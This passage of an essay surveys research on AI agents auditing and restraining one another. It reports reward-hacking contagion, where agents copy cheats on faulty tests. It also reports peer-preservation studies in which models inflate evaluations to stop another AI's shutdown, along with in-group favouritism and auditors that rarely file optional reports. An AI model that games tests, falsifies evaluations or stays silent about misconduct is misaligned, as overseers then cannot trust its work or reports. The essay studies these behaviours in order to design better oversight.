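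Ruan and Zhang measure an owner's visibility as the share of all connections between services that the owner can see. A company that can see 300 of the 1,000 connections in a job scores 0.3. Recording every connection on a public blockchain raises the score to 1. But the record shows only which service did which task, not what the service did internally, so a payments service that took a little from each transfer could still look normal.

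The agents still all depend on the same blockchain, basic contracts and "clerk" agents, which the system supplies to register identities, run debates, inspect the process and turn agreed rules into code. The clerks can't vote, but a fault in the one that writes the code could affect every contract. The voting agents may also be alike. Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents will collectively behave well. But if reasonable owners all rented the same flawed model, their agents would all bring the same flaw to the legislature.

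One reason to let agents write their own rules comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources. In the experiments that Ruan and Zhang cite, groups achieved only 37% of the possible benefit when they couldn't communicate, and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. People also obeyed rules they had made themselves more than identical rules somebody else had imposed, though the same may not be true of AI agents.

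A companion working paper by Ruan (2026), *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, gives the judges a stronger position, because they must verify a result before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. But disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation its members run through blockchain software, so the protection for humans depends on who the members are. The framework also runs on a token from the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works, so Ruan has a commercial interest in the design.

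### A different kind of mind

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain it was. Bengio and his colleagues call the system non-agentic because it would have no goals to pursue in the world.

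They suggest using the Scientist AI as a guard on AI agents. Whenever an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a simple software rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold set by humans. For an agent that acts often, the threshold has to be very low. If each of 10,000 actions independently has a 0.01% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 63%.

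A guard that has no goals has no reason to accept a bribe, so its lack of goals works against collusion more directly than a change of developer does. It helps less with honest mistakes, because the guard would probably learn from much the same data as the agent, and both could overlook the same danger. People also have to define harm for the guard, and it won't block a harm that the definition leaves out. It is also unclear whether developers can train a system to understand an advanced agent's plans without giving it goals.

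### Different developers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but thought OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well as its own overall. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one factual test, while its own models answered more and made more errors.

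Here the checkers were companies, and their staff decided what to test and what to publish. Only a model's developer could act on a finding by changing or withdrawing the model. A rival has a motive to look for faults, much as Madison's branches do, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them, like the competitors in Brin's scheme of rewards for denunciation. The two companies trained their models in similar ways, sold them to similar customers, and could each end the arrangement by refusing access. An independent evaluator such as METR has less to gain from embarrassing a developer, but it also depends on the developer for access.

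### When agents see others cheat

These designs work only if a system that finds misconduct acts on it, and in recent experiments AI agents have often joined in instead. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before collecting the data.

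Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Under the instructions, agents could not write code to fit particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent therefore either reported the faulty test or submitted correct code that failed it. A cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that the test expected. Such cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

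When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

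Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, 68% of agents cheated when the record stated that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, compared with 96% when the acceptance stood. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record copied it. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass a faulty test that honest code can't pass.

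Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent in each network cheated every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some problems may have tempted whole neighbourhoods at once, which would exaggerate the gap. Size alone doesn't explain the cheating, because only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty record.

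The effect sometimes lasted. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they hadn't. In the networks, though, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The experiments can't show whether mixed groups behave better, because no team contained live agents running different models. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other three repeated the main tests on other models separately. Those models differed greatly. One accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid doesn't treat these differences as a fixed ranking, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

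A model that refuses to cheat could still protect a mixed team if the others listened to it. In Vaid's experiments, whether they listened depended on when and where it spoke. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. In a separate test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A note in the record itself made almost no difference. Vaid arranged for these warnings, so the experiments don't measure how often an agent would choose to give one.

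### Paying to punish free-riders

Punishing someone usually leaves the punisher worse off, while everyone else benefits without giving anything up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents would punish others at their own expense. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game. Before each round, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Each copy then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was divided equally. Each member of the first group also received another 20 tokens, and could spend one token to give another member one token or to take three away.

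If all seven join that group and six contribute everything, the seventh gains about 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing. It saves 20 but loses 20 × 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 4.6, from its own share of the pool. The other six can cancel this gain by spending one token each, which takes 18 from the free-rider. But each of them has an incentive to save its token and let the others punish. If only two are willing, they have to spend three tokens each to cancel it.

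People who played a similar game punished more than they rewarded, with 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model rewarded more than it punished, with 0.00 to 0.88 punishments for every reward. Some groups cooperated well while enforcing the rules almost entirely through rewards. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B nearly always joined the institution that allowed sanctions, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the human players, and had no free-riders. But copies of o1-mini contributed a quarter of the tokens or less in 69% of their decisions, and still gave more rewards than punishments. They joined the institution with sanctions only 28% of the time.

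Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length mostly cooperated less than ordinary ones. For example, o1-mini's stated reasoning was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones rank. The study shows that a group can cooperate well with many rewards and few punishments. But every group consisted of copies of one model, so the study doesn't show how such a group would treat a less cooperative newcomer.

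Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, separate agents' willingness to inspect others from their willingness to punish them. The agents draw on a shared resource, such as a fishery, that collapses if they take too much. In the version with simple programmed agents, each agent picks another at random every round, inspects it with probability m and, if it has taken more than the agreed limit, punishes it with probability p. An offender can expect m × p punishments a round. Adding agents doesn't improve deterrence, because there are also more agents to inspect. When the researchers removed punishment halfway through a simulation with these agents, cooperation faded.

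### Mixed groups facing a shared loss

Agents could also restrain each other by adjusting to what the others do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a probability that the researchers varied. Players who split the target equally put in 20 each and keep 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens, so reaching the target is worthwhile on average when the risk is above 50%.

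Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, because almost every copy contributed exactly 2 units in every round. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced a copy of Gemini, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, just short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with one copy of Qwen because they usually contributed slightly more than their share. Mixing models also helped in some cases. Groups of Qwen alone almost never reached the target, but five copies of Qwen reached it in most games when joined by one copy of Grok 4.20, which contributed more than its share.

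So the result depended on which models were in the group and how much margin they left, as in the pricing experiments. The game has no punishment, and nobody could have responded to a failure to pay in the last round anyway. The game most resembles a check that works only if every party does its share. The office is safer in this respect, because either auditor can freeze a transfer even if the other does nothing.

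In this game, the agent that contributes least earns the most in its group. Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if agents copied the model that earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, and at a 90% risk of catastrophe the group reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In larger populations with random groups, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Similarly, a manager who keeps the auditors that get through the most work might end up with those that spend the least time checking.

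### Protecting other models

An auditor may have to recommend that a manager shut down the system it checks. In 2026 Potter and colleagues reported that AI models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI, for example by giving it a better evaluation than it deserves. The models resisted more when their records described the other AI as a good colleague.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, though its size sometimes differed a great deal. A further test of four models replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation, and the results did not differ significantly. Special loyalty to AI systems is therefore a less likely explanation. The models may be lenient towards any colleague whose future depends on their report.

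Models also differ in how they handle such a decision. Yang tested four models in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* and sorted them into three profiles: overriding the shutdown, refusing to take part, and complying fully. An open refusal is less dangerous to a manager than a falsified evaluation, because the manager can see the refusal and ask a different auditor.

These studies didn't compare models from the same family with models from different ones. The best evidence for that comparison comes from research on a milder form of favour. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models helped, comforted or protected another AI in seven work settings. Averaged across the settings, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often for models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 did so less often for its own. These differences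 were at most 13 percentage points.

For Claude, the name mattered more than the actual model. In one setting where Claude could give some of its resources to a coworker, it did so 51% of the time when the coworker was GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5. Claude seldom mentioned the name in its explanations. It usually said that sharing with a supposed Claude was efficient, and that it refused others because it needed to concentrate on its own task. A thief that called itself Claude might therefore get some of the benefit of being Claude, just as false similarity scores increased cooperation in Kundu and colleagues' games.

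Sharing resources is very different from hiding a theft, and Cassel and colleagues stress that nobody has established a link between such favours and collusion. When they repeated the test closest to an auditor's work, in which Claude monitored conversations between other agents, its preference for its own model family did not reappear.

Labels also affect whether a model will disagree with others. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven other participants agreed on. When the others were unlabeled, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. This fell to 6.9% when the others were labeled as coming from a different model family. It rose to 16.4% when they were labeled as coming from the same family, but that increase could be due to chance.

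This makes an auditor from another family look more independent, though not because it thinks harder. Assigning the models to a meaningless "Group Blue" and attributing the wrong answer to "Group Green" reduced conformity even further, to 4.2%. A model that discounts outsiders may also ignore them when they are right. Averaged over several kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and this rose to 21.4% when one outsider gave the correct answer. Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, so a manager has a fairly easy way to reduce them.

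Seeing how others behave can influence agents more than a group label does. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide ten points between a member of each group. When agents lost nothing by giving, the name alone typically led them to give about six points more to their own group. When they could keep the points for themselves, the gap fell to about two. Watching ten rounds in which each group favoured its own members then added between 3.5 and 8 points to the gap in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. The favouritism almost vanished when agents had watched both groups treat everyone equally, and it reversed when they had watched agents favour the other group.

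Chen's groups were not model families, and a name like "Claude" may carry more meaning for a model than "Blue" does. But the result is consistent with Vaid's, where agents followed their teammates' example even against written instructions. Some of the newest models were less affected. GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions after the ordinary rounds, though it showed favouritism after reading a scripted history of strong bias.

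### Being able to check and being willing to

The reviewer in Vaid's experiment was GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that wrote the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The model could therefore recognise this kind of cheating and wasn't lenient towards copies of itself, yet as a programmer it usually cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. This large difference in behaviour between the two jobs supports Drexler's emphasis on separate roles. The cheats were fairly blatant, though, and a subtle theft would be a harder test of a reviewer's ability.

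The reviewer had to accept or reject each submission. Models seem much less likely to object when objecting is optional. In one setting used by Cassel and colleagues, an automated reviewer sends abusive comments to an agent that works under the model being tested. Several models often comforted the agent, but none filed a complaint about the reviewer in more than 10% of its trials. In another test, Claude monitored hostile conversations between agents, and intervening meant leaving other conversations unread. In the half of the hostile conversations where this affected its decision, Claude always intervened if fewer than three others would go unread, and intervened less often as that number rose.

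Asking a model what it would do isn't a reliable test of willingness either. In the collective-risk game, several models could correctly state whether paying or keeping their money was worth more at a given risk, but they still paid the same amount at every risk level above zero.

The share of thefts an auditor exposes is the share it notices multiplied by the share of those it reports. An auditor that notices 95% of thefts and reports 10% of those exposes 9.5%, while a less capable one that notices 60% and reports 80% of those exposes 48%. Choosing an auditor that makes different mistakes from the payments system raises only the share it notices. Requiring a verdict on every transfer might do more to raise the share it reports.

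A direct test would give mixed teams of models a theft to discover. In some teams, each auditor would have to approve or reject every transfer. In others, auditors could report problems but would not have to. The researchers would also vary the auditors' actual models independently of the names they saw for each other, as Cassel and colleagues did, to see whether a shared origin makes an auditor keep quiet about something it has noticed.
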